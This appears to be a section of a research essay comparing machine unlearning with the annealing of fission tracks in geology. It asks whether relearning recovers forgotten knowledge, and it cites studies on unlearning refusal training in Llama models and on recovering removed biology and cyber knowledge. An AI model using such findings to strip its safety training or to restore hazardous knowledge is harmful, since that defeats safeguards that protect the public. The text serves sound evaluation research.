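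Geologists can trade temperature against time, so a short furnace run can stand in for millions of years of milder heat. Nobody has found a similar rule for unlearning that works across methods and converts gentle steps into harsh ones. The noise setting $\alpha$ in UNDO is closer to temperature than the learning rate is, but its effect depends on the skill and on the repair that follows.

### Does recovery decline smoothly?

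If unlearning behaves like annealing, making it gradually stronger should gradually reduce what relearning can recover. UNDO supports this prediction for unlearning that adds noise and then repairs the model. The evidence on ordinary methods is incomplete and does not fit as well. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU, the model's general ability declined before recovery did. Xu and colleagues' harshest gradient ascent prevented recovery only by destroying the model's other abilities too.

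In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) mixed the weights from before and after unlearning in 16 evenly spaced proportions. The mixtures behaved much like the original model for a large part of the range, then showed strong forgetting within a short stretch. On a benchmark of books and news, the models' ability to repeat passages word for word declined before their ability to answer questions about them.

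A steep stretch is consistent with the comparison, since tracks also lose most of their length within a limited range of temperatures. But Cheng and Amiri measured the mixtures' answers, not what the mixtures could relearn. A mixture of two models may also differ from a model halfway through unlearning.

To settle the question, researchers could apply one method at ten or more strengths, with several random seeds, and give the same relearning test to every resulting model, the original model and several reference models. They would need to report results for each fact. If half the facts return completely and the other half not at all, average recovery is 50 per cent even though no fact is partly erased, whereas in a crystal each track does shorten. The Encyclopedia warns that an entrenched analogy can lead researchers to construct data that conform to it, and reporting only averages could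 have that effect here.

### Can unlearning reach complete erasure?

At temperatures above the partial annealing zone, old tracks disappear. Strong enough unlearning should similarly produce a model that relearns no faster than a reference model. UNDO also supports this. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Complete erasure therefore seems possible in small networks, although UNDO needed 60 to 80 per cent of the computation used to train the filtered model.

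*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) uses a theoretical analysis to reach a similar conclusion about gradient ascent. Gradient ascent eventually gives the network the same balance between features as retraining does, but this can take almost as long as full retraining. Training on random labels does not reach that balance, even with further fine-tuning on the retain set.

Unlearning methods that use less compute than retraining often remove knowledge less fully. *UNO* (2025) gave unlearned image generators 50 steps of relearning and compared them with a retrained generator. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model recovered more of the forgotten attribute than the retrained one. Results differed greatly on other collections, so success on one collection does not show that a method will work on others.

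A model might also seem to have lost knowledge completely because something is blocking relearning. When Xiao and colleagues combined their method with two others on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on biology questions was 29.5 per cent after unlearning and fell to 26.1 per cent after relearning. Without a reference model, these figures do not show whether the knowledge was gone or only blocked.

The best test would be to continue unlearning past the point where the model relearns at the same speed as several reference models. Once a crystal has lost all its old tracks, further heating cannot erase any more. If further unlearning makes the model relearn more slowly than the reference models, the unlearning is adding an obstacle to relearning. The earlier match in speed might then have been a coincidence, with remaining knowledge speeding up relearning about as much as the obstacle slowed it down.

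### Does only the present state matter?

The principle of equivalent time is that a track's present length and temperature determine how fast it shortens next, regardless of its history. The same prediction for a model is nearly trivial if its present state means all its weights, because the next training step depends only on the weights, the data and the optimiser's running averages. The useful version is that one measured quantity, such as accuracy on the forgotten facts, is enough to predict what further unlearning will do.

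Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, provide strong evidence against this version. They first studied linear regression. Suppose two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders, so that their weights differ by $\Delta\theta_0$. After $t$ identical steps of gradient ascent on $k$ examples, the difference is

$$\Delta\theta_t=\left(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\right)^t\Delta\theta_0.$$

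Here $X$ contains the inputs to forget, $\eta$ is the step size and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Any difference between two models along a direction that these inputs use grows by a fixed factor at each step. A difference that grows by 5 per cent per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. Two models that start out similar can therefore make very different predictions by the end.

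The team then trained language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets. One dataset taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, and the researchers placed it first, second, third or last before making the models unlearn it. Among the versions of two Llama models, some pairs made nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged within a few steps of unlearning.

Refusals were usually hardest to remove when the models had learned them last. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. Heating a crystal has the opposite effect, shortening the newest tracks fastest.

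Training order also affected how far the forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of each unsafe reply and then made it unlearn one. Only the targeted wording became less likely with four of the six training orders, but both wordings did with the other two.

Xiao and colleagues report a similar problem with relearning. They compared two models, unlearned by slightly different methods, that scored 23.6 and 23.9 per cent on questions about the unlearned cyber material. After the same relearning, the models scored 38.9 and 32.6 per cent. Accuracy after unlearning therefore did not determine how much knowledge relearning would restore.

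Together, these results contradict the prediction for the quantities that testers usually measure. However, none of the experiments exactly tests equivalent time, which concerns tracks that began alike but were heated differently. To do that, researchers would need to apply one unlearning method to two copies of the same model, using a short, harsh schedule on one and a long, gentle schedule on the other until both reached the same accuracy. They would then unlearn both further in the same way. Small differences between the copies would not count against the comparison, because geologists find that length only approximately describes a track's condition.

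### Whether springs or savings fit better

Unlike a fission track, Ji and colleagues' elastic spring tends to return to its original state. Xiao and colleagues' formula for relearning makes the comparison with a spring more exact, because a spring released in thick oil returns along the same exponential curve. A network would be like many springs of different stiffness, which would explain why relearning reverses some changes quickly and hardly affects others. But Xiao and colleagues' analysis assumes that relearning leads back to the old weights, so it describes the return but doesn't explain why it happens.

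The explanation for recovery matters most when the new training data seem unrelated to the forgotten material. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies small networks that recover an erased logical clause after fine-tuning on other clauses, and proposes two explanations. The erasure may be so shallow that almost any small change to the weights can undo it. Alternatively, the clauses may share features, so training on some of them pushes the weights back towards their old values.

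Only shared features would pull the weights back toward their values before unlearning, somewhat as a spring would. The direction in which the weights move can help distinguish such a return from random change. In a network with a million weights, a random change has on average only a millionth of its squared length in the direction of the earlier weights, so a much larger share would indicate a directed return.

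A spring is also a poor model of permanent loss. It should return however far it is stretched, unless it deforms permanently, but the strongest UNDO models did not recover quickly. It also doesn't account for the traces that Huang and colleagues found after reversing safety training.

Ebbinghaus's savings can be measured without assuming any mechanism, so they are the best of the three for judging whether someone could recover knowledge. They can also be negative, which covers cases where unlearning obstructs relearning. Glarou and Jaggi's largest suppressed model needed about 21 times as many tokens as the filtered one to catch up on medical papers. With the filtered model as the standard for first learning, the savings are about −20. Reduced length has no equivalent to this negative value.

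Savings depend on the relearning material and on what counts as success. Yoon and colleagues found that recovery does not rise steadily with more training, so the result can also depend on when the tester stops. Savings can miss traces that do not affect relearning, such as unusual patterns in a model's answers to unrelated questions. The fission track is still the better comparison for such traces, because geologists also identify past treatment from a measurement without restoring what was there before.
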